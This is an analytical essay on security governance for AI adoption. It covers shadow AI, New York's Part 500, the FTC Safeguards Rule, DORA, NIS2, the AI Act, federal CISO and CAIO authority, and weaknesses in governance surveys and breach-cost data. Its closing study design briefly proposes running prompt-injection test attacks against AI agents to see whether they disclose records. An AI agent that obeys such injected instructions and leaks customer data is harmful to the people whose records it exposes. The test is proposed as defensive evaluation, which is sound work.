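The usual objection to these controls is that staff will bypass them, and the shadow AI at the Australian infrastructure operators and at FinCo supports this. A strict gate may therefore protect less than a lenient one.

Suppose 100 employees want an AI writing assistant. A six-week review removes 90% of each user's risk, but only 30 people wait for it and the rest use a free chatbot. A one-day review removes 60% of each user's risk, and 90 people go through it. If everyone poses the same risk at the start, the six-week review removes 27% of the total risk and the one-day review removes 54%. These figures are invented, but a company can't tell how much risk a review removes without knowing how many people go through it.

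An approved alternative must be quick to obtain. The federal guide describes two methods a company could borrow. Under an authorisation to use, an agency relies on an existing review and avoids what NIST calls a "potentially costly and time-consuming authorization process". A type authorisation uses a single set of documents to cover many identical installations of one system. A company could review one writing assistant thoroughly, then give it to any employee on the day they ask, under the same conditions. Sure makes a similar case for building permission checks and record-keeping once and letting every project reuse them.

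Speed won't be enough if the approved tool is much worse than the free one. Someone has to keep improving the approved assistant after launch, and that work needs a budget.

The objection is also much weaker against some gates than others. An employee with a phone can get around the purchase gate in a minute, but to connect an unapproved agent to the customer database, they need credentials the agent can use, and they may not have any. They could still export a list of customers and upload it, so the data team should also limit bulk exports. It makes sense to approve writing tools quickly and fairly generously, and to be strict about which systems can read or act on customer records. A marketing employee who can get the approved assistant within a few hours has little reason to look elsewhere, and a three-week review of a database connection affects far fewer people.

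## What power do laws and regulators give security leaders?

A company that sets up these gates can also remove them, and a new chief executive might do so to speed up sales. Power granted by law would be harder to take away. But most cybersecurity and AI laws require the company to achieve certain results and let it choose who may refuse approval.

These laws do one or more of four things. A few give a named officer the right to approve or refuse something. Some assign an officer duties, such as running the security programme or reporting to the board. Some require the company to tell investors how it manages security, and some make directors answerable for security. Only the first is a decision right, though a CISO can cite any of the four in an argument.

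| Rule | Who must follow it | What it gives a security leader | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 23 NYCRR 500 | Banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in New York | Duties, and **approval of some substitute controls** | 1 November 2024 for the newest governance rules |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Financial companies other than banks, such as mortgage brokers | Duties, and **approval of two kinds of substitute control** | June 2023 for the main security duties |
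| SEC governance disclosures | Companies that report to the SEC | A public description of the role | Annual reports from December 2023 |
| DORA, Article 6 | Financial companies in the EU | Independence, if the CISO runs the control function | 17 January 2025 |
| NIS2, Article 20 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy and health | Nothing directly, but directors are answerable | National laws due by 17 October 2024 |
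| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using high-risk AI in the EU | Authority for whoever oversees the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

### How New York dropped "adequate authority"

New York came close to writing a CISO's authority into law. Its cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, known as Part 500, has required them to have a CISO since 2017. In November 2022, the New York State Department of Financial Services' draft *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2022) required companies to give the CISO "adequate authority" to keep cyber risks under proper control. Under the draft, a CISO would also have been able to direct enough resources to the security programme.

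The department defended its wording in response to comments from financial companies and their lawyers. Levine's *Reading the Fine Print* quotes the reply, which said that the CISO would not get a "blank check" and would still go through the normal budget process. The department also argued that even an experienced CISO who reported directly to the chief executive would be ineffective without enough staff or tools.

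The department's *Revised Proposed Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (June 2023) kept the authority wording but moved it into the definition of a CISO. On a strict reading, a security leader without adequate authority would no longer have counted as a CISO, so the company would have broken the requirement to have one.

Two trade groups for banks and securities firms, SIFMA and BPI, asked the department to delete the wording. In their August 2023 letter, *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies*, they warned that the wording "could misplace responsibility" for a failure to fund security. If the law said that the CISO could direct resources, a shortage would look like the CISO's fault, even if the chief financial officer had refused the money. The objection is reasonable, and CISOs themselves make a similar complaint about being held accountable for things they don't control.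 But the groups' members also had an interest in keeping control of their own budgets.

The department's final *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) dropped the authority wording. It defines the CISO as a qualified individual responsible for overseeing and implementing the security programme and enforcing the security policy. It requires the board, or an equivalent body, to confirm that management has allocated enough resources, rather than empowering the CISO to direct them. The trade groups had wanted less of boards, suggesting only that they receive enough information to judge the funding. The change otherwise follows their letter fairly closely, though the department may have had other reasons for it. The governance requirements took effect on 1 November 2024, according to the law firm Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023).

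CISOs probably lost less than the history suggests, because the draft did not define "adequate", change the budget process or mention other departments' purchases. It might have mattered most after a breach, when the regulator could have asked whether the CISO had enough power to prevent it.

The department can still ask something similar. In a 2022 enforcement action, it criticised the cryptocurrency company Robinhood Crypto because its chief compliance officer reported to the director of product operations and did not formally report to the parent company's board. As Levine recounts, the department concluded that the compliance side couldn't influence staffing and resources. The case concerned a compliance officer and a company with other failings, so a CISO shouldn't rely on it too heavily, but it shows that a regulator may hold an officer's weak position against the company even if it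 broke no rule on the officer's standing.

### The approvals that New York's CISOs do have

Suppose an insurer in New York builds an AI assistant that searches its claims files. Part 500 requires multi-factor authentication for anyone who uses the company's systems, and the sales staff find the second login step tedious. The head of sales can't waive the requirement, and only the CISO can approve a substitute. The approval must be in writing, and the substitute must be "reasonably equivalent or more secure". The CISO's authority to make this decision comes from the regulation rather than from the company.

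The CISO has similar rights over a few other controls. If encrypting stored data is infeasible, the CISO can approve another protection. At larger companies, the CISO can also approve alternatives to blocking commonly used passwords, monitoring devices for suspicious activity and collecting security logs in one place. Under the 2023 amendment, companies must encrypt sensitive data that they send over outside networks, and the CISO can no longer approve an alternative. This may make customers safer.

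These approvals all concern exceptions to particular controls. If the head of sales wants the assistant to read every claims file, the CISO has no comparable right to refuse. Part 500 requires the company to limit each user's access to what the job needs, but it doesn't specify who judges the need. The CISO can argue that wide access would break the regulation, which carries more weight than citing internal policy. If the head of sales disagrees, the company's own rules determine who has the final decision.

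The CISO also gains influence from having to sign the company's annual compliance filing. Every April, the company must either certify that it materially complied with Part 500 during the previous year or admit that it didn't and explain what it will do about it. The chief executive and the CISO must both sign whichever document it files. A CISO who refuses to sign a false certification therefore leaves the company without a valid filing until it corrects the document or finds a new CISO.

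But this influence comes late. If the insurer launched its assistant in May 2026, the signatures covering that year would not be due until April 2027. A CISO also has no grounds to withhold a signature over an unwise AI project that complies with Part 500. Anyone who signs takes on some of the personal exposure that worried CISOs after the SolarWinds case.

The chief executive's signature may help the CISO more than the CISO's own signature. A chief executive who has to sign in April has a reason to ask in January which problems remain, and can order other parts of the company to fix them. SIFMA and BPI wanted the senior manager who oversees the CISO to sign instead, arguing that chief executives are often not deeply involved in cybersecurity. The department kept the requirement for the chief executive to sign because it wanted the person in charge of the business to be involved.

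### The FTC's Qualified Individual

The FTC's Safeguards Rule uses much the same design for financial companies outside banking. Each company must designate a "Qualified Individual", who need not be a CISO, to oversee, implement and enforce its information security programme. According to the eCFR's *§ 314.4 Elements* (text as of August 2026), this person has approval rights over alternatives to encrypting customer information, whether stored or in transit, and over alternatives to multi-factor authentication.

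The Qualified Individual must also report to the board in writing at least once a year. The report covers risk assessments, suppliers, test results and security incidents, and recommends changes, which the board doesn't have to accept. The written risk assessment must describe how the company will reduce or accept each risk, but the rule doesn't specify who can accept a risk.

Both the New York and the FTC rules require an incident response plan that defines "levels of decision-making authority". A company must therefore settle in advance who decides what during an attack. Neither rule requires the same for decisions made before an attack, such as who may connect an AI agent to the customer database.

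### New York's AI letters of May 2026

Neither rule mentions AI, but both apply to it. When New York's Department of Financial Services amended Part 500 in 2023, it declined to add a separate section on AI and said it expected companies to cover AI in their risk assessments and security programmes. *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes two letters the department sent to the industry in May 2026. The letters deal mainly with advanced models that help attackers find and exploit software flaws faster. In them, the department suggests quicker repairs, closer monitoring and human checks on code written by AI.

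The letters add no new requirements and give CISOs no new powers, but they may still be useful to a CISO because the department has cited earlier letters when settling enforcement cases. Part 500 also requires a company to update its risk assessment whenever a change in technology materially changes its cyber risk. A CISO could reasonably argue that giving an AI agent access to all customer records is such a change, and that the company should assess the risk before the agent goes live. The assessment might delay the launch, but the CISO would still need someone else's agreement to stop it.

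### Disclosure and answerable directors

The SEC's 2023 rules require companies to describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and what part management plays. The description covers which managers or committees are responsible, what relevant expertise they have and whether they report to the board. The rules do not specify how a company must divide authority. The office-equipment company could comply by truthfully disclosing that its CISO advises on AI projects and that business heads decide.

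Disclosure can still put some pressure on a company. Directors may not want to tell investors that the security leader has no say over AI, and a large customer may ask about it. But annual reports tend to describe security in general terms, and a company could satisfy the rule without mentioning AI purchases. A flattering description also exposes the company and its CISO to claims like those in the SolarWinds case.

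Article 20 of the EU's NIS2 directive places duties on the management body, usually the board, and doesn't mention a CISO. The management body must approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how the organisation carries them out. Its members must have training, and they can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures.

NIS2's power to suspend executives, which Fastly cited, applies only to people at the level of chief executive or legal representative in organisations the directive classes as essential. Few CISOs hold such a position. NIS2 probably helps CISOs more than it threatens them, because directors who could be liable have a reason to listen to them. How much it helps depends on the country, since NIS2 takes effect through national laws and many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them.

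DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, comes closer to protecting the security leader's position. Article 6 requires financial companies, except very small ones, to make a control function responsible for managing and overseeing technology risk. That function must be independent enough to avoid conflicts of interest, and separate from both internal audit and the teams that manage the risk day to day. DORA names the three lines of defence as one way to do this.

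If the CISO leads the control function, this independence makes it harder for a CIO to suppress a warning about a favourite AI project. A bank whose CISO reports to the CIO may need to explain to its supervisor how the function is independent. Article 6 protects the function's right to examine and object, but doesn't give it a veto over a contract or a release. DORA leaves ultimate responsibility for technology risk with the management body, so a bank could comply even if its board approved an AI agent over an independent CISO's objection.

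### Who has authority over high-risk AI in the EU?

The EU's AI Act includes the word "authority", which New York deleted. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them in that work. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The sales agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, even though it could leak the whole customer database.

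Under Article 14, developers should design such systems so that an overseer can disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, and interrupt it. The overseer's authority is for taking these actions. At a company that uses AI to screen applicants, the overseer might be a recruiter who can put a rejected applicant back on the list. The recruiter needs no authority over which screening system the company buys or what data that system can access.

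The organisation chooses its overseers, and nothing in Article 26 suggests that the CISO should be one of them. Another part of the article might be more useful to a CISO. It requires the organisation to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A security flaw that let an outsider alter hiring decisions could meet that test. The duty falls on the organisation, so the CISO would still have to convince whoever can switch the system off, but a legal duty to suspend it is a stronger argument than the CISO's recommendation alone.

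None of this is binding yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for most high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and lending, to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Companies can give their overseers this authority earlier, but reluctant managers can cite the new dates as a reason to wait.

### Federal CISOs with a legal mandate

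In US federal agencies, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) sets out a CISO's responsibilities, including developing and running an agency-wide security programme. The agency's CIO designates the CISO, as CyberScoop notes, so the CISO's authority mostly comes through the CIO.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 24 large agencies in *Federal Chief Information Security Officers* (2016). It found that 13 had not fully defined the CISO's role as the law required. For example, some had not given the CISO a role in making sure that the agency tested its security controls or had procedures for responding to incidents.

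GAO also asked the 24 CISOs how far various factors challenged their authority. The table combines those who answered "large extent" and "moderate extent".

| Factor | Large or moderate extent | Not at all |
|---|---|---|
| **Competing priorities between operations and security** | **18** | **2** |
| Coordination with component organisations | 13 | 5 |
| Coordination with other offices | 12 | 9 |
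| Getting information from contractors | 12 | 2 |
| Oversight of indirect reports | 12 | 6 |
| Oversight of IT contractors | 12 | 6 |
| Place in the hierarchy | 10 | 9 |
| Getting information from component organisations | 9 | 5 |

The bureaus inside a department, called component organisations, often have their own managers and security staff. The Regulatory Review's *Defining the Role of the Chief Information Security Officer* explains that security staff sometimes reported to their ordinary superiors instead of the CISO, and that security then got too little priority. A CISO could be responsible for the whole agency's security even though many of the people doing the work reported to someone else.

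More CISOs had trouble with competing priorities (18) than with their place in the hierarchy (10), and nine said their place was not a problem. This fits the earlier conclusion that a better reporting line doesn't settle a dispute with a department that has other goals.

The survey covered every CISO in the group, so it has no sampling error, but the answers are the CISOs' own opinions. A bureau chief might have said that the CISO interfered too much. The survey is also ten years old and predates current AI tools.

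### Eight years to correct a job description

GAO made 33 recommendations to the 13 agencies. Most were only to add a missing duty to an agency's policy. Some agencies acted within about a year, and the Justice Department had defined its CISO's role in developing security policy by 2017. Others were much slower, even when they had agreed with GAO. The State Department took until 2023 to define its CISO's role in incident response, and the Department of Transportation finished one of its corrections in February 2025, eight and a half years after the report.

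GAO usually closed these recommendations because a policy now contained the required wording. The closures don't show whether CISOs could more easily overrule a bureau that wanted to delay a repair.

GAO had asked the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, to clarify the CISO's role in making senior officials do their part and in holding staff accountable. OMB only partly agreed and did not intend to issue the guidance directly, and the recommendation was still open in March 2025. Federal CISOs therefore had a mandate from Congress but no central guidance on how to use it when colleagues didn't cooperate.

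### The law that lets CIOs block contracts

Congress gave federal CIOs a much stronger power than it gave CISOs. Under the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014 (FITARA), most large agencies may not sign a contract for information technology unless the CIO has reviewed and approved it. An agency can use a committee for this if the CIO participates fully. For smaller purchases, the CIO can delegate the approval to someone who reports directly to them. The requirement covers AI software in the same way as any other software.

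Agencies often failed to follow the approval requirement in its early years. In January 2018, GAO reported that 22 agencies had identified about 78,000 IT contracts for fiscal year 2016 but missed more than 31,000 others, to which they had committed $4.5 billion that year. In a random sample of 96 contracts at ten agencies, only 11 had gone through the approval that OMB's guidance required.

A CIO can't review a contract that nobody has identified as IT, just as the security team couldn't review the $7,200 writing assistant it never saw. Both reviewers' power depends on other people sending them the paperwork.

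Many CIOs also lacked the rank to insist. Nextgov's *CIO Authority 'Still a Major Issue' Across Government* (2016) reports that two years after FITARA, half of the CIOs at major agencies did not report to the agency's head or deputy head. Members of Congress were grading agencies on how well they applied the law, and the scores were improving, but GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (August 2018) still called for "critical actions" to address shortcomings in how agencies carried out the CIO's responsibilities.

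The CIO has the power to refuse an AI contract, so a CISO who objects to one must first persuade the CIO. That may be difficult if the contract is part of the CIO's own plan.

### What the White House requires for AI

In April 2025 OMB issued two memoranda that give agencies detailed instructions on AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. They replaced Biden administration memoranda but kept much of the structure, including CAIOs and governance boards. At least 57 agencies had already appointed CAIOs by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

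OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) says that CAIOs must have the "necessary authority" to do their job. That job is largely to promote AI, coordinate, advise and list the AI the agency uses, so the phrase alone guarantees them little power. The stronger powers are in the rules for "high-impact" AI, which covers systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, critical infrastructure or sensitive government information. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators.

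| Decision about a high-impact use | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a listed use is really high-impact | An agency official, who must notify the CAIO of a "no" in writing. The CAIO can reverse it at any time |
| Whether a small pilot may skip the minimum practices | The CAIO |
| **Whether to waive a minimum practice** | **The CAIO, who cannot delegate this downwards** |
| Whether to accept the remaining risk | A trained official at the "lowest appropriate level", who signs |
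| Whether to stop a use that breaks the rules | The agency must stop it, but the memorandum names no officer to give the order |

Together, these rules give the CAIO something close to a veto. If a benefits office wanted to use AI to decide claims without testing it first, the CAIO could refuse a waiver. The use would then break the rules, and the agency would have to "safely discontinue" it. The CAIO could also stop a system already in use by revoking its waiver. Each waiver needs a written reason specific to the system. The CAIO must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary, so a careless waiver could become embarrassing.

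The memorandum separates the person who accepts a risk from the person who checks it, much as Campos and colleagues recommended. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the impact assessment, and their comments must go to the official who accepts the risk. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for what the system is meant to achieve. In the benefits office, this would probably be a programme manager. The agency still needs a separate authorisation to operate for the underlying computer system.

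The CISO gets none of these powers. Each large agency must have an AI governance board, chaired by the agency's deputy head with the CAIO as vice-chair. The board must include representatives from nine areas, one of which is cybersecurity. A chair that senior can settle most disputes between departments. But OMB doesn't say how the board should vote or whether its refusals are binding, so the CISO's influence depends on each agency's own rules.

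Federal CAIOs have the same conflict of interest as CAIOs in companies. MeriTalk quotes a White House fact sheet that describes CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". A CAIO with that brief could easily see granting waivers as part of the job.

The waiver rules also don't apply to systems that don't count as high-impact. An AI agent that writes routine emails to suppliers, for example, might have access to a great deal of information without making decisions about anyone's rights. The memorandum's definition of an AI system also excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors. The memorandum's scope is broader than that definition, so the AI features in these products may not be entirely exempt, but they are the kind that suppliers switch on without asking.

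M-25-22 sets requirements for AI contracts. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* explains that agencies must keep the ability to regularly monitor and evaluate an AI system's performance and risks, and that contracts must comply with the minimum practices for high-impact AI. This helps anyone who later investigates a problem, because the supplier has already agreed to the monitoring. M-25-21 adds that contracts should stop suppliers from using an agency's data to improve their commercial products without the agency's express permission.

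Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow the minimum practices. The documents should show which uses have waivers and who signed to accept the risks, but not how often a chief AI officer persuaded a department to drop a bad idea or how often a department avoided asking one.

### How far the federal experience applies to companies

A large company may have subsidiaries with their own budgets and technology staff, much as a federal department has bureaus, and its business units also put their own targets ahead of security. If agencies failed to send contracts to a reviewer whose approval the law required, a company should expect even lower compliance with an internal policy that nobody checks.

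Companies have some advantages over federal agencies. A chief executive can rewrite a signing rule in a week and dismiss a manager who ignores it. A federal official may need new guidance from OMB to change the rule, and may face strong employment protections when trying to dismiss someone. A company that buys most of its software through one purchasing system can also block unapproved orders automatically. Many agencies had separate contracting offices, which made it harder to find all their IT contracts.

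But federal agencies have had an outside auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which names the agencies in its published findings and returns years later to check what has changed. Most companies have no such auditor. Without GAO's audits, Congress might have assumed that agency CIOs were approving IT contracts because the law required it. Companies in lightly regulated industries don't have the legal requirement either.

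Internal auditors could fill part of this gap by copying GAO's method. They could pick 50 AI purchases at random from invoices and card statements and check how many had the required approval. A sample taken from the committee's own records would miss every purchase that had bypassed the committee.

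## Do these arrangements reduce security incidents?

An audit of this kind can show whether people get the approvals they need, but not whether those approvals prevent leaks, and there is little evidence either way. Most surveys of AI governance measure respondents' confidence or how much AI they use, and breach-cost studies include only organisations that have already had a breach. The closest thing to a direct test concerns IT decisions at American universities before the current wave of AI tools.

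### "Readiness" in the Cloud Security Alliance survey

The title of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) is one of the boldest claims made for AI governance. The press release describes an online survey, from summer 2025, of 300 IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Both organisations have something to promote, since the resulting report recommends security frameworks from each of them.

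The security team leads the protection of AI systems in 53% of organisations. Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* reports that deployment is shared more widely, among dedicated AI teams, IT departments and cross-functional groups, and that CISOs often oversee the AI security budget alongside technology and business leaders. Many security teams therefore protect systems that other people decided to introduce, using budgets they only partly control.

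The claim about readiness is based on comparisons between organisations at different stages of writing their AI policies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Governance* (2025) reports the main results.

| Measure | Comprehensive policies | Partial guidelines | Policies in development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident in protecting AI systems** | **48%** | **23%** | **16%** |
| Train staff on AI tools | 65% | 27% | 14% |
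| Early adopters of AI agents | 46% | 25% | 12% |
| Have tested AI for security work | 70% | 43% | 39% |
| Use AI agents for cybersecurity | 40% | 11% | 10% |

None of these measures counts incidents. Respondents reported their own confidence, and some of them may have helped write the policies. Governance programmes usually include staff training, so it is unsurprising that the two occur together. Only 26% of organisations, or about 78 respondents, had comprehensive policies, and even in this group fewer than half were confident.

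Splitting the answers by type of policy doesn't show that governance is the *strongest* predictor, because that would require comparing it with other possible predictors, such as company size or the security budget. The Cloud Security Alliance also argues that formal governance reduces shadow AI by giving staff less reason to avoid the security team. This is plausible where approval is quick, but at FinCo the formal process was so slow that it had the opposite effect.

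Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an organisation has incidents. In AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), more than four in five organisations were confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data, but between 62% and 72% of those confident organisations reported AI-related incidents of unauthorised access. AvePoint sells data governance software, so it benefits from alarming results. The figures would also be more informative alongside the incident rate among organisations that weren't confident.

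### Where the 54% and 3.5-times figures come from

*AI Governance Programs* (Bansal, 2026) states that 54% of organisations can't say who owns AI governance, and that organisations with mature governance deploy AI agents at 3.5 times the rate of those without it. It gives no source for either figure. Bansal is chief operating officer of Schellman, an audit firm that certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001. The Alliance republished the Schellman article in August 2026.

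The 3.5 figure is almost certainly the ratio of two percentages from Schellman's own survey. Schellman (2026) reports that 78% of organisations with mature governance had AI agents in production, against 22% of those whose governance was still developing. These percentages count companies with any agents in production, so they don't measure how many agents a company runs or how fast it launches them.

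The research firm Researchscape ran the survey in April and May 2026. It questioned 525 people involved in AI governance at US companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue. Respondents rated the maturity of their own programmes and may have rated it too highly. About 74% thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, but only 57% had a formal AI governance policy, so at least 17% expected to pass without one.

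State of AI's *Everything You've Been Told About AI Governance Slowing You Down Is Wrong* (2026) points out that a company with good engineers, a large budget and committed executives could easily have both mature governance and working agents. The article reasonably concludes that nothing in the survey supports the idea that governance holds agents back, but the survey can't rule it out either, because the same companies might have launched their agents sooner with fewer checks. A high rate of deployment also isn't a security success in itself, since each extra agent gives attackers another account to try.

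The 54% figure looks like a mistake. Schellman's *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026) contains two results of 54%, and neither matches Bansal's claim. One is the share of organisations that regularly report on AI governance to their board or top executives. The other is the share of organisations testing or running agents that *have* assigned clear roles and accountability for the agents' decisions, which is close to the opposite of what Bansal wrote. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) also concludes that organisations can usually "easily name an owner" for AI decisions.

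Bansal also writes that 86% of organisations have AI agents live. In Schellman's survey, 86% had tested or piloted agents but only 46% had them in production, so Bansal's figure may be another mistake. The IANS and Artico figure of about one in six is the better estimate of how many companies have no single accountable executive.

### Fewer breaches at universities with centralised IT

*Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020) examined 504 US higher-education institutions over four years. Those that made IT decisions more centrally had fewer breaches. The abstract does not give the size of the effect.

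Centralisation was associated with a larger benefit at institutions with more varied IT. This makes sense, because a university whose departments all use the same few systems has less need for a central office to impose common rules. The association was strongest in public universities and in those that do a lot of research.

The data contain 1,278 observations, each covering one institution in one year. Only one observation includes two breaches, so the outcome is effectively whether an institution had a breach in a given year. Liu and colleagues also recognised that comparing breaches with security measures from the same year could be misleading. A university may spend heavily on security just after a breach, which would make the spending look like the cause.

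That precaution doesn't rule out other explanations. Well-run universities may both centralise their IT and take better care of their data. Choi cites the study as showing that centralised decisions lower the likelihood of a breach, but an association can't establish that. An earlier conference version of the study, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2017), reached the same result with 505 institutions, but it isn't independent support.

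Huang believes the findings apply well beyond universities, according to Maryland Smith (2020), the business school where Huang works. The school also reports that higher education suffered 16.8% of data breaches between 2005 and 2015, second only to healthcare. A company whose departments each choose their own AI tools resembles a university with varied IT. A central office could have reviewed the $7,200 writing assistant and refused to give the sales agent an account that can delete records. Choi also cites Tanriverdi and colleagues (2025), who found that company-wide data analytics platforms can make systems less complex and improve security. This fits the idea that central decisions help by reducing variety.

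But the study measured who makes IT decisions, not whether a security leader can reject them. A university could centralise IT decisions under a CIO who ignores the CISO. AI is also harder to centralise than the IT of that period, since suppliers add it to existing products and employees can use it on their own phones. Most companies are neither public bodies nor research institutions, so the association may be weaker for them.

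The study therefore gives moderate support to central control over things a central office can withhold, such as logins and database access. It gives much less support to centralising every AI decision, and none to giving those decisions to the CISO. Since large organisations in van der Meulen's survey moved faster when they delegated decisions, a company may have to trade speed against security.

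### Breach costs with and without AI governance

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at these organisations. The table shows how much lower the average breach cost was where each factor was present.

| Factor | Difference in breach cost |
|---|---|
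| Security built into software development | −$227,192 |
| Encryption | −$208,087 |
| **AI governance technology** | **−$191,893** |
| Identity and access management | −$189,838 |
| **AI governance policies** | **−$147,097** |
| **CISO appointed** | **−$113,840** |
| **Board-level oversight** | **−$110,772** |

AI governance policies are associated with a reduction of about 3% in the cost of an average breach. Having a CISO and having board oversight came last among the 21 factors associated with lower costs. The figures can't be added together, because IBM examined each factor in isolation and a company with a CISO is likely to have encryption too.

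IBM sells security products, some of which appear in this list. Ponemon acknowledges that its sample isn't random, that it probably favours organisations with mature security programmes, and that factors it didn't measure could explain some results. These weaknesses make a 3% difference too small to rely on.

A more basic problem is that every organisation in the study had a breach, so the figures can suggest which breaches cost less, but not which companies avoid them. They can even make prevention look harmful. Suppose a company has two breaches a year, costing $1 million and $5 million, for an average of $3 million. If better governance prevents the cheaper one, the total falls from $6 million to $5 million, but the average rises to $5 million.

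IBM's 2026 edition covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that the share with a finished AI governance policy fell from 37% to 32%, while the share with a security incident involving an AI model or application rose from 13% to 21%. The fall in policies may not have caused the rise in incidents. IBM studies different organisations each year, and they were probably using much more AI by 2026, which would have increased incidents with or without policies.

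Only 19% of the organisations coordinated their governance and security teams. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) quotes IBM's warning that the lack of collaboration "could lead to blind spots", which is a reasonable prediction but not a measured result.

The 2026 figures on access controls are more informative because they allow a comparison that IBM's 97% figure the year before did not. Among organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper AI access controls. Across all 602 organisations, 40% applied access controls to their AI models and data. If both figures describe the same controls, then just under half of the organisations whose breach did not involve AI had them, far more than the roughly 8% among those whose breach did.

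Part of the gap probably comes from the questions. An organisation might have some access controls but not what IBM considers proper ones, and people who have just investigated an AI breach are more likely to judge their controls inadequate. Even so, the gap is a stronger sign that access controls are linked to incidents than anything in the data on policies, committees or job titles. It concerns what an AI system can access, regardless of who in the company had the authority to decide that.

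### How a useful committee can look harmful

Even a survey that counted incidents at companies with and without an AI governance committee could give the wrong answer. Suppose committees prevent a quarter of AI security incidents, but companies with committees also monitor their systems better, so they notice 80% of their incidents while the others notice 50%. Suppose also that 80 of 100 large companies have a committee, as do 20 of 100 small ones. The table shows the yearly average per company.

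| | With a committee | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies: incidents suffered | 6 | 8 |
| Large companies: incidents noticed | 4.8 | 4 |
| Small companies: incidents suffered | 1.5 | 2 |
| Small companies: incidents noticed | 1.2 | 1 |
| **All companies: incidents noticed** | **4.1** | **1.6** |

Companies of either size suffer 25% fewer incidents with a committee but notice 20% more, so better detection makes the committees look harmful, as it does with reported breaches. A survey that also didn't adjust for company size would show about two and a half times as many incidents at companies with committees, because most of those companies are large.

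Now suppose ten of the large companies without a committee set one up in December because of that year's incidents. A survey in January asks whether each company has a committee and how many incidents it had over the past year. The survey counts those ten companies and their incidents in the group with a committee. The average for companies without one falls from 1.6 to 1.3, and the survey finds about three times as many incidents per company among those with a committee.

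In a survey of financial companies commissioned by Anjuna (2026), a security company, 20% knew they had had an AI security incident and another 21% weren't sure. If the unsure companies are also the ones with the weakest governance, counting them as free of incidents would make weak governance look more effective than it is. Box, which sells document management software, attributes part of the low incident count at companies in the early stages of AI use to undetected incidents.

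Companies are also becoming less able to detect the unapproved AI use they would need to count. *The State of AI 2026* (2026), Osterman Research's page on AvePoint's survey of 750 enterprise leaders, reports that the share of organisations that can't tell whether staff use unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026.

Breaches also prompt reforms. In IBM's 2025 study, 49% of organisations planned to spend more on security after their breach, and 26% of those planned to buy AI governance tools. About one in eight organisations in the study therefore planned to buy such tools because of a breach. A researcher counting tools a year later would have seen these organisations as having both good governance and a bad security record.

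General competence can bias a comparison the other way. A company with careful managers may have both a good committee and few incidents even if the committee has no effect, which would make governance look more effective than it is. The same difficulties affect Fastly's comparison of AI-first companies with other companies. They may also help explain why the studies of executives' IT expertise reached opposite results for chief executives.

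### A study that could measure the effect of authority

A large group of companies with, say, 60 subsidiaries could run a fair test among them. It would first install the same monitoring everywhere, so that no subsidiary appeared safer just because it missed more incidents. Every subsidiary would then send its AI projects to the same security experts, using the same forms. The experts' refusals would be binding for 30 subsidiaries, chosen by lottery, and advisory for the other 30. After a year, the advisory reviews would become binding too, so the group wouldn't withhold a possibly useful protection for long.

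Because both halves would get the same experts and paperwork, a difference between them would show the effect of authority itself. The lottery would also spread large subsidiaries, careful managers and recent breaches roughly evenly between the halves. The researchers should check this balance before the study starts, because chance can leave one half with more of the biggest subsidiaries.

Real leaks would be too rare to serve as the main measure. If 5% of subsidiaries had a serious AI leak each year and binding reviews cut this to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 subsidiaries in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Test attacks would give an answer sooner. An outside team could try the same set of prompt injections on every AI agent, without knowing which subsidiaries had binding reviews. If 30% of agents disclosed a record under advisory reviews and 15% did under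 binding ones, about 120 agents in each group, or four per subsidiary, would be enough if their results were independent. Agents in the same subsidiary tend to share weaknesses, so researchers would need somewhat more.

The researchers would also have to look for shadow AI, for instance in network logs and card statements. Otherwise, binding reviews might seem to work only because staff had hidden their riskiest projects. They should count the projects that each subsidiary abandoned or delayed too, because a subsidiary that refused every AI agent would pass all the test attacks but gain nothing from AI.

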